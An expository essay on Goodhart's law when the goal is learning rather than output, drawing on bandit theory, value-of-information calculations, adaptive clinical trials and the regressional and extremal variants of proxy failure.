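# Goodhart's law when the goal is to learn rather than to produce

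## Goodhart's law, and how learning differs from producing

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a reliable guide to a goal once people or machines start working to raise it. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who made a similar observation about monetary policy in 1975. Teachers, managers, social scientists and AI researchers have since applied it to exam results, hospital statistics and the reward signals used to train software. Most of the familiar cases involve producing something. The law also holds when the goal is to learn, as in an experiment or a course of study, but the failure is harder to notice there because there is little to inspect when the work ends.

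Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, imagines a teacher who notices that students who ask questions learn more, and so announces that part of the grade will depend on how many questions each student asks. Learning is the goal, G. The number of questions is the proxy, M, a measurable stand-in for learning that students now have a reason to raise. Optimisation pressure is how strongly the grading scheme rewards a high M. Students will ask far more questions if questions count for half the grade than if they count for one per cent. Before the announcement, M rose with G, presumably because curious students both asked more and learnt more. Afterwards, a student can raise M without learning anything, and Manheim expects some of the new questions to interfere with everyone else's learning.

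Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) formalise this in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. A "regulator" cares about G(s), where s is a state of the world, but does not know enough to act on it, and so acts on M(s) instead. In the simplest case, the regulator accepts only states in which M(s) is at least some threshold c, and a higher c means more optimisation pressure. A Goodhart effect occurs when this optimisation makes the statistical relation between G and M collapse, though in practice the relation may only weaken, or may reverse. Manheim and Garrabrant sort the causes into four variants: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

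### Goodhart, Campbell, Strathern

In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation but could not set it directly, so many of them adopted targets for the money supply, which they might be able to manage. Each country tended to pick whichever monetary aggregate (one of several ways of counting money) had shown the steadiest relation to national income so far. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down. Governor Bouey of the Bank of Canada reputedly said, "We did not leave the monetary targets; rather they left us." In his own account, which a central-banking blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart allows that the oil shock and the property boom and bust would have disturbed the relations anyway. But he was struck that the breakdown looked worst for the aggregates that the banks had chosen as targets.

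At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant it half as a joke, and he says that only "some limited empirical observation" supported it. Chance may also explain part of what he saw. If a bank picks the aggregate with the best record out of several, some of that record is probably luck, so the relation would have looked worse afterwards even if nobody had tried to control anything. socialscience.international's *Charles Goodhart* quotes a stronger version from his book *Monetary Theory and Practice*, in which the regularity "will collapse" when a government relies on it. Given the limited evidence, "tend to" seems the better wording.

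Goodhart compares his law with the Lucas critique, the macroeconomic argument that a new policy changes how people behave, so relationships estimated under the old policy stop holding. He thinks his law contains the core of that argument and is somewhat broader. Authorities that set a target also like to show they have met it, and may ignore it when others manipulate the figures.

The American social scientist Donald Campbell reached a similar conclusion by studying social programmes, arguably before Goodhart did, according to Manheim and Garrabrant. Campbell (2011), a reprint of a 1976 paper, sets out what he called "pessimistic laws", which hold that the more officials use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt the indicator, and the more the indicator corrupts the process it was meant to monitor. When an employment office rated its staff by cases handled,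 they rushed the interviews; when it rated them by placements, they concentrated on the people who were easiest to place. Where some police departments were under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the share of crimes solved, a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, apparently including some he had not committed. Soviet nail factories made their largest nails when the plan counted weight and their smallest when it counted nails. Campbell also gave school achievement tests as an example.

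Campbell admitted that this evidence was "predominantly anecdotal", though one comparison is a little stronger. In Chicago, vote counting had elaborate safeguards and the census had few, yet people distrusted the voting figures and trusted the census. Campbell thought this was because votes had long decided who got jobs, money and power, while until recently nobody had used the census for political decisions. This is only one city, but it suggests that the amount of pressure on a number can matter more than the safeguards protecting it.

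The best-known wording of Goodhart's law came last, in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern about the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." McIntyre (2000) credits her with restating Goodhart "more succinctly and more generally", following Keith Hoskin's work on the history of accountability. Her example was the upper second-class degree, which distinguishes students less and less as everybody comes to expect one. More recently, *When university metrics backfire* (2026), from the higher-education think tank HEPI, describes academics at British universities who manage their publication portfolios and fit their research topics to what they believe journals want, in some cases just to survive in the job.

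These wordings mean different things. Goodhart was talking about prediction, where a relation that economists had relied on stopped holding. Campbell was talking about people under pressure, and about damage to the work as well as to the number. Strathern kept the idea that a good measure is lost, but left out the statistics and the mechanism. In *Goodhart’s and Campbell’s Law are different*, alexwlchan relays Cat Hicks's complaint that people who cite Goodhart's law mostly mean Campbell's.

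The distinction separates two questions that can have different answers: whether optimising the proxy still improves outcomes, and whether the proxy is still informative. Suppose every student in the classroom now asks exactly five questions a lesson. The count no longer shows who is learning, but the class as a whole might be learning more than before. Suppose instead that questions take up half of every lesson, so everyone learns less, while the keenest students still ask the most. Ranking students by the count still gives the correct order, even though the policy has failed. Strathern's sentence covers only the loss of information, while Campbell's also covers the harm.

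### Output and knowledge

A bad target could distort what the nail factory made, but an inspector could still pick up a nail, and a builder who needed a different size could complain the following week. Nails are output, the value that work delivers while it is going on. Knowledge delivers its value when someone acts on it. In a clinic, the patients cured this month are output. The clinic's finding about which drug works better is knowledge, and it helps no patient until a doctor prescribes differently because of it. This may happen years later in another hospital, and the doctor may not know where the finding came from.

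Someone has to judge the clinic's research long before then, to decide whether to renew the grant or stop the trial. Manheim counts this among the basic reasons metrics fail, because when outcomes come too late to measure, only intermediate ones are left, and nobody may know how those relate to the final goal. His example is education, whose aims include life satisfaction, fitness for the future job market and informed citizens, which all take decades to show. Colleges can measure grades and completion rates sooner, but he reports that these are poor guides to the long-term outcomes.

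So people who try to reward learning nearly always reward a proxy for it, such as successes during a trial, a test score, the number of searches an investigator made, how surprising the observations were, or the number of findings in the final report. People reasonably choose these proxies because each usually goes along with learning, as asking questions did in the classroom.

One fair objection is that knowledge can itself be a product. A laboratory sells reports, a student leaves with a qualification, and some people want to understand things they will never act on. Valuing knowledge by its effect on later decisions leaves out that last kind of value, but it allows the rest to be expressed as a number.

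### What a piece of information is worth

Decision theorists worked out this number around 1960. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* describes the value of information as the benefit of learning an uncertain outcome before choosing. In the simplest setting, which the paper traces to Schlaifer (1959), it is an expected gain in money. Later writers measured it as a gain in utility, or as the most that a person should pay to find out. In words, it is the expected value of the best choice after the signal, minus the value of the best choice now. In symbols:

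V = E[ max over a of E(U(a) | x) ] − max over a of E(U(a))

Here a is an available action, U(a) is how well it turns out, x is the signal, such as a test result, and E is an average over what the decision-maker does not yet know. With the signal, the decision-maker chooses an action for each result and then averages over the results, whereas without it they must average first and then choose a single action.

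Suppose drug A cures 60% of patients. Drug B is new and cures either 40% or 70%, with equal probability. A perfect test would reveal which.

| | If B cures 40% | If B cures 70% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give A now | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Give B now | 40% | 70% | 55% |
| Test B, then choose | 60% (A) | 70% (B) | 65% |

Without the test, the doctor's best choice is A, which cures 60% of patients. With the test, the doctor can expect to cure 65% of later patients, a gain of 5 percentage points. That is 50 more cures on average if there are 1,000 later patients, but even a very good test adds no cures if there are none.

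That average combines two very different outcomes. Half of the time, the test shows that B is worse, the doctor keeps prescribing A, and no patient is better off than before. The other half of the time, the test leads to 100 extra cures per 1,000 patients. A manager who looked only at results would call the test a waste in the first case and a triumph in the second, although it was equally worth running in both. A clinic that gives everybody A cures more people today, on average, than one that is testing B, so its record looks better even though it learns nothing about B.

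No study of B can be worth more than a perfect test. Real tests make mistakes, which reduce their value faster than one might expect. If the test is right 80% of the time whichever kind of drug B is, a favourable result raises B's expected cure rate to 64%, which is enough to switch, and the test is worth 2 points. If it is right 65% of the time, a favourable result raises B's expected cure rate to only 59.5%. The doctor has still learnt about B, since the chance that it is the good drug has risen from 50% to 65%, but the test is worth nothing because A remains the better choice whatever the result.

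*A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* states that information has value only if it changes a decision. Its example is a health policy that is worth adopting if it prevents more than 500 strokes. If everyone already agreed that the true figure was above 500, a study to estimate it more precisely could not change the decision to adopt the policy.

A surprising result isn't necessarily useful either. If B in the example might instead cure either 5% or 55% of patients, the test would tell us far more about B, and either result would be more dramatic. But neither would make B better than A, so the test would be worth nothing for this decision. It could still matter to a different decision, such as what to give a patient who is allergic to A, because the value of information always depends on the decision it is used for.

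Another difficulty is that the value of several small pieces of evidence together can differ from the sum of their separate values. If the doctor runs the test that is right 65% of the time twice on the original drug B, with independent errors, and both results are favourable, B's expected cure rate rises to about 63% and the doctor should switch. The two tests together are therefore worth roughly 0.9 points, although either alone was worth zero. So a supervisor cannot in general value each experiment as it comes in and add up the values. The supervisor might be tempted to count experiments instead, but the count rises just as fast when the experiments are about a drug that could never beat A.

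The learner who faces these proxies may be a person, such as a student whose school looks at test scores. It may be a program that explores an unfamiliar environment and receives a reward for observations it failed to predict. Or it may be an investigator, human or automated, who runs trials, searches the literature and reports findings to somebody else. In each case, the mistake is to treat gathering information as if it were the product.

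## Decide whether the work is meant to learn or to produce

A clinic with two drugs and a queue of patients can try to cure as many of them as possible, or it can try to find out which drug is better. Statisticians study this choice as the multi-armed bandit problem, named after "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. A gambler faces several machines, or arms, each with its own unknown average payout, and plays one in every round. Each play earns something and reveals a little about that arm, but nothing about the others.

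There are two common ways to score the gambler. Cumulative regret is the total amount lost over all the rounds by not always playing the best arm. Simple regret ignores what happened during the rounds. At the end the gambler recommends one arm, and simple regret is how much less that arm pays on average than the best one. If μ* is the average payout of the best arm, μ(t) that of the arm in play at round t, and μ(rec) that of the recommended arm, then after n rounds:

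cumulative regret R = (μ* − μ(1)) + (μ* − μ(2)) + … + (μ* − μ(n))

simple regret r = μ* − μ(rec)

Cumulative regret matters when the work is meant to produce, and simple regret matters when it is meant to learn. *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) contrasts two kinds of trial. In a trial for a severe disease, everyone taking part is ill and the wrong treatment may do them great harm, so the investigators should care about cumulative regret. A company choosing between formulas for a cosmetic cream tests them before selling one, so it should care about simple regret, because what counts is the cream it ends up selling. *Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Audibert, Bubeck and Munos) adds the example of a mobile phone that briefly tests several noisy channels before a call. Simple regret matters here too, because the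 caller only notices the channel the phone settles on.

### Why earning well limits learning

Earning and learning conflict only over how fast the gambler's recommendation improves. Suppose the gambler recommends an arm at random, in proportion to how often they played each one. The expected simple regret then equals the expected cumulative regret divided by n, the number of rounds. So if the average loss per round shrinks towards zero, the recommendation gets better too.

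Bubeck and colleagues proved a limit on that speed. Take any rule for choosing arms that guarantees an expected cumulative regret of at most C × ε(n), whatever the arms' success rates. Here ε(n) describes how the regret grows with the number of rounds, and C is a constant that may depend on the success rates. Now take any three or more arms that either succeed or fail, with success rates that all differ and are all below 100%. For at least one way of ordering these arms,

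expected r ≥ (Δ / 2) × e^(−D × ε(n))

where Δ is the gap between the best arm and the second best, and D is another constant that depends on the arms. The smaller the guaranteed cumulative regret, the larger this lower bound on simple regret. No clever analysis at the end can get round it, because the theorem covers every way of turning the results into a recommendation. The condition about ordering is there to exclude luck, since a gambler who always recommends the first arm will be right whenever the first arm happens to be best.

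This is because a rule with low cumulative regret can't keep checking arms that look bad. If the best arm starts with a run of failures, it looks to the gambler just like an arm that never pays. The guarantee must also hold when the arm really never pays, so the rule can play such an arm only about ε(n) times before leaving it alone. If the early failures were bad luck, the gambler will never find out. The proof supposes that the worst arm has also failed every time, so the gambler can't tell the best arm from the worst by their results.

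Cumulative regret grows logarithmically at best, and in that case ε(n) is ln n. Simple regret then has a lower bound proportional to n^(−D), so it can fall only polynomially. If the gambler instead plays all the arms equally often and recommends the one with the best average, simple regret falls exponentially.

The difference is large. Suppose a reward-seeking rule tries an arm that looks bad about ln n times in n rounds. In 1,000 rounds that is about seven tries, and an arm that succeeds half the time will fail seven times in a row with probability 1/128. In a million rounds it is about 14 tries, and the probability is 1/16,384. Making the experiment a thousand times longer reduces the risk by a factor of only 128. If the gambler instead sampled three arms evenly, each would get about 333 tries in the first 1,000 rounds, and the chance of 333 straight failures is negligible. Sampling evenly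 can still lead to the wrong choice when two arms have similar success rates, but that risk also falls exponentially with the number of rounds.

Bubeck and colleagues warn that this result applies only to long experiments. They ran simulations with 20 arms and between 40 and 200 rounds. In one of them, 18 arms succeeded 10% of the time, one succeeded 50% of the time and one 90%. Even with 200 rounds, equal sampling gives each arm only ten plays, so most plays go to obviously poor arms. The reward-seeking rule was UCB (upper confidence bound), which plays the arm with the highest average so far plus a bonus for arms with few plays. It soon concentrated on the better arms, and with a moderate number of rounds it made better recommendations than equal sampling. Equal sampling eventually does better, but by then the simple regret is usually tiny, sometimes too small for the computer to register.

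So chasing rewards may be a reasonable way to learn in a short search through many options, because dropping an obviously bad option helps with both learning and earning rewards. The two aims conflict later, when the gambler can either keep playing the favourite or test its closest rivals again.

A gambler who only wants to learn can also stop playing the arms that look worst. Audibert and colleagues found that splitting plays equally is the best policy with two arms, but often far from the best with more. Their alternative, Successive Rejects, divides the budget into phases. In each phase it plays all the remaining arms equally often, then removes the one with the lowest average reward. The chance of choosing the wrong arm falls exponentially as the budget grows, at close to the best possible rate. Unlike a reward-seeking rule, Successive Rejects plays the runner-up as often as the leader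 until the end.

### An example with two treatments

Suppose one treatment works for 70% of patients and another for 50%. A clinic has 100 patients for a trial and decides in advance how many will get each treatment. It then recommends whichever treatment had the higher success rate in the trial, and 10,000 later patients receive it.

| Patients on the better and the worse treatment | Expected successes in the trial | Chance of recommending the worse treatment | Expected successes lost among 10,000 later patients |
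|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 60 | about 2% | about 37 |
| 90 and 10 | 68 | about 11% | about 226 |

The error rates come from a normal approximation. The true difference is 20 percentage points, and the difference that the clinic observes varies around this with a standard error of

√(0.7 × 0.3 / n₁ + 0.5 × 0.5 / n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of patients on the better and the worse treatment. The standard error is 9.6 points for the even split and 16.5 points for the uneven one. About nine-tenths of the variance in the uneven trial comes from the ten patients on the worse treatment, so adding more patients to the other group would hardly help. The clinic gets the answer wrong when the observed difference falls below zero, and each wrong answer costs 2,000 of the later patients a success.

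The uneven trial gains eight successes now and loses about 189 later. A supervisor who judged the two trials by their successes would rate the uneven one higher. The count would accurately show how those 100 patients did, but we would learn more from the other trial.

Which trial does more good overall depends on how many later patients will need the treatment. The two break even at about 420 later patients, and the uneven split does more good if there are fewer.

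But the clinic can put 90 patients on the better treatment only if it already knows which one that is. If it picks the wrong one, it gets 52 successes and still has about a 10% chance of a wrong recommendation. A clinic that chose by coin toss would average 60 successes, the same as with an even split, but with more than five times the risk of error. To gain anything from an uneven split, the clinic has to learn which treatment is better during the trial.

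### What adaptive clinical trials have found

Some clinical trials try to do this with response-adaptive randomisation, in which investigators shift the odds of assignment towards the treatment that has done better so far. *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (2015) compares several rules for shifting the odds in a simulated trial of 148 patients, where the control treatment works for 30% of patients and the new one for 50%. The trial's statistical power is its chance of detecting this difference.

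| How the trial assigns patients | Power | Expected successes |
|---|---|---|
| Equal chance of each treatment | 81% | 59 |
| Thompson sampling | 80% | 65 |
| Gittins index | 36% | 70 |
| Always the treatment that looks best so far | 23% | 68 |

If every patient had received the better treatment, the expected number of successes would have been 74. Assigning patients by the Gittins index came close to that number. The index scores each treatment by its estimated success rate plus a bonus for what the investigators could still learn about it. Using it put an average of 129 patients on the better treatment and 19 on the other, but reduced the trial's power by more than half.

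Always choosing the treatment that looks best did worse than the Gittins index on both measures. With this rule, researchers can settle on the wrong treatment after a few unlucky results. So even when a trial is meant only to help its own patients, researchers have to do some learning.

Thompson sampling assigns patients at random, with odds that depend on how likely each treatment is to be the best one. The simulation used a cautious version that starts with equal odds and shifts them gradually. It produced six more successes than equal assignment, with almost the same power. The power comparison makes Thompson sampling look slightly better than it is, because the trial wrongly declared a difference 6.6% of the time when there was none, against 5.2% with equal assignment, and a test that gives more false positives also finds more real differences.

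In a single trial, Thompson sampling can also give more patients the worse treatment, the opposite of what its users want. In *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, Robertson, Lee and colleagues (2020) simulated trials with 200 patients and two treatments, which worked 25% and 35% of the time. Standard Thompson sampling produced 65 successes on average, against 60 for equal randomisation. But in about 14% of its trials, the worse treatment went to over 20 more patients than the better one. Tossing a fair coin for each patient led to this in 7% of trials.

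Robertson and colleagues reject the general claim that adapting a trial to its results must reduce its power. A designer can fix the power and then choose the split that leads to the fewest failures. With two treatments that either work or don't, that split assigns patients in proportion to the square roots of the success rates. For the 70% and 50% treatments above, this puts about 54 of every 100 patients on the better treatment and 46 on the other. The risk of a wrong recommendation stays at about 2%, but the trial gains less than one success per 100 patients over an equal split. In their simulation of 200 patients, the rules that aimed for this split also gained only about one success. Keeping the power in a two-treatment trial therefore means giving up most of the benefit to patients. With three or more treatments, shifting patients away from a clearly poor treatment can improve both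 power and patient outcomes.

The most notorious adaptive trial, from 1985, tested ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body, on critically ill newborn babies. The investigators drew each baby's treatment from an urn and changed the urn's contents as results came in. One baby received the conventional treatment and died, and 11 received ECMO and survived. The result was very good for the 12 babies, but so lopsided as evidence that it helped prompt a second randomised trial, this time with fixed odds. Robertson and colleagues say that the controversy kept investigators away from adaptive randomisation for about 20 years. They also point out that the trial used only one of many adaptive rules, and is a poor basis for judging the rest.

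Adaptive trials can also mislead if patients or care change during the trial. Later patients may do better for reasons unrelated to the treatment, and more of them will be on whichever treatment was ahead. In one simulation that Robertson and colleagues cite, the success rate on the control treatment rose by up to 24 points during the trial. The false positive rate went from 5% to almost 25% under a rule aimed at helping patients, but hardly changed under a design that aimed to preserve power. The trend has to be large to increase false positives this much, and some methods of analysis correct for it, though they usually reduce power.

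### Which part of a research project to do first

A researcher makes a similar choice when deciding what to work on first. If every part of a project must succeed, the number of finished parts is a tempting proxy for progress, and the quickest way to raise it is to start with the easy parts. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, used to work this way. In his essay *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, he describes finishing all the easy parts, then finding an obstacle in the hard one that forced him to scrap the whole plan and made most of the finished work useless.

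He recommends ordering the parts by how much information they provide per unit of time. The information is valuable because it can change a decision. If one part proves impossible, the researcher can skip the rest. Starting with the hardest part isn't always right, since a part may be hard because it takes a long time or because it is likely to fail.

In his main example, Steinhardt compares an easy task and a hard task in two ways. The easy task takes 30 minutes and succeeds 90% of the time, while the hard task takes four hours and succeeds 40% of the time.

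One way to choose which task to do first is to calculate how much time an early failure would save. The easy task has a 10% chance of failing, which would save 240 minutes of work on the hard one, or 24 minutes on average. The hard task has a 60% chance of failing, but that would save only 30 minutes, or 18 minutes on average, so the easy task should go first.

The other way is to calculate each task's failure rate. If a task takes T hours, succeeds with probability p, and is equally likely to hit a fatal problem at any point in the work, its failure rate is −ln(p) / T. This is 0.21 per hour for the easy task and 0.23 per hour for the hard one. By this measure, the hard task should go first, but the difference is small.

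The answers differ because the methods rest on different assumptions about when a researcher learns that a task has failed. In the time-saved calculation, the researcher learns this only at the end, so finding out that the hard task has failed always takes four hours. The failure-rate calculation lets the researcher find out at any point, and a task with a 60% chance of failure will often fail well before the four hours are up. Real tasks are probably somewhere in between.

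Here, changing the order of the tasks shortens the expected length of the whole project by a few minutes at most, while finding out about failures early shortens it by more than an hour. If failures appear only at the end of a task, the project takes 246 minutes on average with the easy task first and 252 with the hard task first. If they can appear at any time, it takes about 170 minutes with the easy task first and 169 with the hard task first.

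Order matters much more when the tasks are less evenly matched. In another of Steinhardt's examples, one task takes 12 hours and has a 90% chance of success, and the other takes two hours and has a 65% chance. Starting with the short, risky task saves 4.2 hours on average, against 0.2 hours for the other order, and both methods favour it. The time-saved method remains practical with many tasks, because the researcher can divide each task's chance of failure by its length and start with the highest result. Steinhardt thought it would become impractical with more than a few tasks because the researcher would have to check every possible order.

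Steinhardt gets a larger benefit from looking for failures before doing a task in full, which he calls "de-risking". A researcher who plans to build a large dataset and then train a model on it could first download a few thousand examples and read some of them. If they are unsuitable, the researcher has lost an afternoon instead of several weeks. Steinhardt separates this from "execution", in which the researcher assumes the plan will work and tries to finish it quickly. Counting finished parts makes sense during execution, but during de-risking it rewards the researcher for avoiding the parts that might fail.

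The evidence for this is mostly one person's experience. Steinhardt reports that he made little progress for over a year and then, after changing his approach, finished a project every four months on average. He says that other changes also helped and that the probabilities in his examples are made up.

Researchers can also rule out an approach too early. Steinhardt warns that a failed attempt may have tested only a tiny fraction of the ways to carry out the idea. Wu (2026), in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty*, makes a related point with a mathematical model. A researcher in the model can work on existing approaches or spend resources to think of new ones. Each approach is either sound or flawed, and the problem is either easy or hard. If the researcher knows how hard the problem is, they should never return to an abandoned approach. If they don't know, the best policy is to alternate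 between new approaches and old ones. When several new ideas also fail, the problem starts to look hard, and the first idea's failure becomes weaker evidence against it. So a failed quick check is a good reason to try something else for now, but dropping an approach for good requires an argument for why it can't work.

### How to tell, and what to do when it is both

The Belmont Report, the standard American statement of research ethics, distinguishes medical practice, which aims to treat particular people, from research, which aims to produce knowledge that applies more generally. Berry (2025), in *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials*, thinks this distinction is out of date. He argues that the real goal of research is also to treat patients well, and that a patient in a trial matters as much as one who falls ill afterwards.

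Berry's position puts learning and producing on the same scale, though they remain different. He gives an example with four patients and two treatments about which nobody initially knows anything. If treatment 1 succeeds for the first patient and fails for the second, both treatments have an estimated success rate of 50%, so the third patient has no reason to prefer either. But the doctor should use treatment 2, because its result will help more in choosing for the fourth patient. That patient's chance of success is then 58%, compared with 55% if the third patient gets treatment 1. For the fourth patient, the doctor should pick whichever treatment looks better, since no later patient can benefit from the result.

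The most useful question about a project is therefore how many later cases its result will affect, compared with the number in the study. Medical statisticians call everyone who stands to benefit, inside the trial or after it, the patient horizon. Coronary artery disease kills about 380,000 people a year in the United States, so almost everyone who could benefit from a trial is outside it. Tay–Sachs disease, a fatal genetic condition, affects fewer than 50 newborns there each year. Berry accepts that a large conventional trial may be reasonable for coronary artery disease but thinks randomising babies with Tay–Sachs would be unethical. *A Bayesian adaptive design for clinical trials in rare diseases* also gives priority to the patients in the trial when they make up a large share of everyone with the disease.

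It also helps to ask what consequences a bad choice has during the work. When a computer program simulates moves in a game, a bad move takes as long to simulate as a good one and hurts nobody, so successes along the way are irrelevant. In a trial on sick people, a bad choice harms patients. Someone should also ask which decision the result could change, and when. If nobody will ever stop and pick one option, as on a website that keeps adjusting its pages to its visitors, cumulative regret may be the right measure for the whole project.

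When the answers are mixed, the simplest remedy is to split the work into two stages, as in Steinhardt's division between de-risking and execution. The team learns first, and its manager judges that stage by the quality of the recommendation. Then the team switches to production, and the manager counts output.

If learning and producing can't be separated, somebody has to decide how much of one to give up for the other. *Achieving the Pareto Frontier of Regret Minimization and Best Arm Identification* (Zhong, Cheung and Tan, 2021) proved that with a fixed number of rounds, no algorithm can be optimal both at keeping cumulative regret low and at finding the best arm. One option is to limit the losses during the experiment and learn as much as possible within that limit. *Beyond ATE* (2025) works out the best accuracy possible under such a limit, and shows that how much loss it takes to improve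 accuracy varies a good deal between experiments. Another option is to combine estimation error and regret in a single score, as *Benefits and Costs of Adaptive Sampling* (2026) does. Either way, it is better to choose the limit or the weights before any results come in, when nobody knows which choice would make the project look good.

A compromise between learning and producing can sacrifice little if the later population is large. In *Optimizing Adaptive Experiments*, Qin and Russo (2024) study experiments that end when the experimenter picks one treatment for everyone else, and they count regret both during the experiment and afterwards. They use a variant of Thompson sampling that picks a leader and a plausible challenger for each person, then gives the leader with a probability that the experimenter sets. Standard Thompson sampling almost always gives the leader. In a simulation with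 six treatments and 100 million people, using the challenger more often made the experiment much shorter and hardly changed the total regret. In theory, the experimenter only has to adjust this probability as priorities change. The remaining effort is still best divided among the other treatments so that the evidence against each builds up at the same rate.

Qin and Russo add that their results don't apply to small populations, expensive experiments or differences that are almost too small to detect. In those cases it may be better to choose quickly and accept a higher risk of being wrong. *Test & Roll* (2018) makes this argument for marketing experiments, where a company tests two versions of something on some customers and then gives the winner to the rest. Conventional sample sizes are too large for this purpose because they ignore the loss from giving some customers the worse version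 during the test. For the 70% and 50% treatments, a conventional calculation (5% significance, 80% power) gives a sample size of about 180 patients. If there are only 1,000 patients altogether, an evenly split trial of that size produces about 18 fewer successes than giving everyone the better treatment. A trial of 100 patients is more likely to pick the wrong treatment, but it loses only about 13 successes.

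## Find which of the four ways the proxy can fail

Even when everyone agrees that the goal of a project is to learn, someone still has to judge the project by something they can count. Suppose a funder supports a hundred research groups and judges each one by the number of questions it reports as settled in a year. That count is the proxy, M. The goal, G, is the number it has really settled, meaning that the answer is right and other people can rely on it. The funder would rather use G but can't know it in time. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* points out that journals have the same problem, because they must accept a study before anyone knows whether it will replicate.

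The count can mislead the funder in four ways, and a remedy for one may not fix another. Garrabrant proposed these four variants, and Manheim and Garrabrant later worked out subtypes for three.

### Regressional: part of a high count is luck

Some groups report settling more questions than they have, because a fluke looked convincing or nobody caught a mistake. Others report fewer, because they are cautious. So M = G + noise. When the funder picks groups with a high M, it gets groups that settled a lot of questions, but also groups whose noise was in their favour. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental variant, because it arises whenever the proxy is inexact.

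If the funder knows how much G and the noise vary from group to group, it can work out how much of a high count to believe. Measure M and G as differences from their averages, so that everything centres on zero, and assume that G and the noise are independent and follow normal (bell-shaped) distributions. Then:

expected G for a given M = M × var(G) / (var(G) + var(noise))

To see why, call the fraction k, and let R be what remains of G after subtracting kM. The covariance of R and M is cov(G, M) − k × var(M). Because the noise is independent of G, cov(G, M) is var(G), and var(M) is var(G) + var(noise). Multiplying that sum by k gives var(G), so the covariance of R and M is zero. R and M are both linear combinations of the same independent normal variables, so zero covariance means they are independent. Knowing M therefore doesn't change the expected value of R, which is zero. Since G = kM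 + R, the expected G given M is kM.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves this formula and shows that it holds approximately for small noise of other shapes.

Suppose the average group settles ten questions and reports ten, and that G and the noise each have a standard deviation of three. Then k is one half. A group that reports 20 is ten above average, and we should expect five of those ten to be real, so it has probably settled about 15.

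If the funder believes the 20, it overestimates what that group has settled, but it may still be choosing the right group. A group that reports 16 has probably settled about 13, so the group that reports 20 is still the better choice. The overestimate is called the winner's curse, and it affects anyone who picks the highest of several noisy scores. *Constructing Goodhart* argues that, under a wide range of assumptions, maximising the proxy is still the best policy if the proxy is the goal plus unrelated noise of roughly constant size.

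This stops being true when some groups are noisier than others. Suppose a second group repeats every experiment before reporting it, which cuts the standard deviation of its noise to one. Its k is 0.9, so if it reports 18, it has probably settled about 17, which makes it a better choice than the group that reported 20. Noise with very heavy tails can also lead to a bad choice. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the goal may then fall as the proxy rises among the top values.

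The usual remedy is to shrink each score towards the average before comparing them. *Embedded Agency* (2019) recommends a Bayes estimate, which combines the score with what we already know about typical values. This sometimes improves the choice as well as the estimate. Suppose true values centre on zero with a variance of one, and every measurement is exactly ten too high or ten too low, with equal probability. A measurement of 10.5 almost certainly means a true value of 0.5, because a true value of 20.5 is practically impossible. A measurement of −8.2 almost certainly means a true value of 1.8, so the option with the much lower measurement is almost certainly better.

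But the funder has to know how noisy the counts are. If it thinks the standard deviation of the noise is one when it is really three, it will credit the group that reported 20 with 19 settled questions instead of 15. *Embedded Agency* also warns that Bayes estimates are often too hard to compute, and are trustworthy only if the possibilities considered at the start included something close to the truth.

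### Extremal: the relation breaks down at the top

Regressional noise is present at every level of M. In the extremal variant, the count works well for ordinary groups but fails for groups with unusually high counts, which are the groups the funder is looking for.

The proxy can fail because the funder learnt too simple a relation, which Manheim and Garrabrant call model insufficiency. Suppose that groups have a fixed amount of time for checking, so the more answers they report, the less they check each one. Each additional answer lowers the share that hold up by one percentage point. A group that reports five answers has settled 95% of them, or 4.75, and a group that reports 15 has settled 85%, or 12.75. If the funder has only seen groups in this range, a straight line fits the results to within a quarter of a question.

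Now the funder looks for groups that report far more. For a group that reports 50, the line predicts about 41 settled questions, but the true figure is 25. For a group that reports 80, the line predicts about 65, but the true figure is 16, the same as for a group that reports 20. The relation between reporting and settling was the same curve all along, but it bent too slightly between five and 15 for anyone to notice. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a machine-learning model that leaves out the higher powers in a polynomial because they barely matter in the training data.

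The relation can also differ between regions. "Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law" calls this a change in regime and gives the example of a wind gauge that reads too low when the wind exceeds what the instrument was built for. Someone could learn the exact relation between measured wind speed and damage on ordinary days and still be wrong about storms. In the research example, perhaps no group can run more than 30 real studies a year, so a group that reports 60 must be doing something else, such as splitting each question into several. Better data on groups that report fewer than 30 could have revealed a curve in the relation, but not what happens above the limit.

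Garrabrant's mathematical example shows how a proxy can track a goal over almost all of its range and still fail at the extreme. In the example, the proxy M and the goal G follow a bivariate normal distribution with a positive correlation, but only points inside a disc of radius r are possible, so M² + G² < r². We draw points and keep the one with the highest M. A higher M brings a higher G when the number of draws is modest, but with enough draws the chosen point lies close to M = r, G = 0, where M is largest.

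If the correlation is 0.8 and the radius is four standard deviations, the average goal changes with the proxy as follows:

| Proxy (standard deviations) | Average goal (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 2.9 | 2.1 |
| 3.5 | 1.7 |
| 3.9 | 0.7 |
| 4.0 | 0 |

The boundary could represent the limit on staff time. A group that spends every hour on reporting has none left to find anything out. Such groups are so rare that they barely affect the correlation across all groups, but a funder who searches hard enough for the highest count will find one. Without the boundary, the average goal would keep rising by 0.8 for every unit of the proxy, and only the regressional effect would remain.

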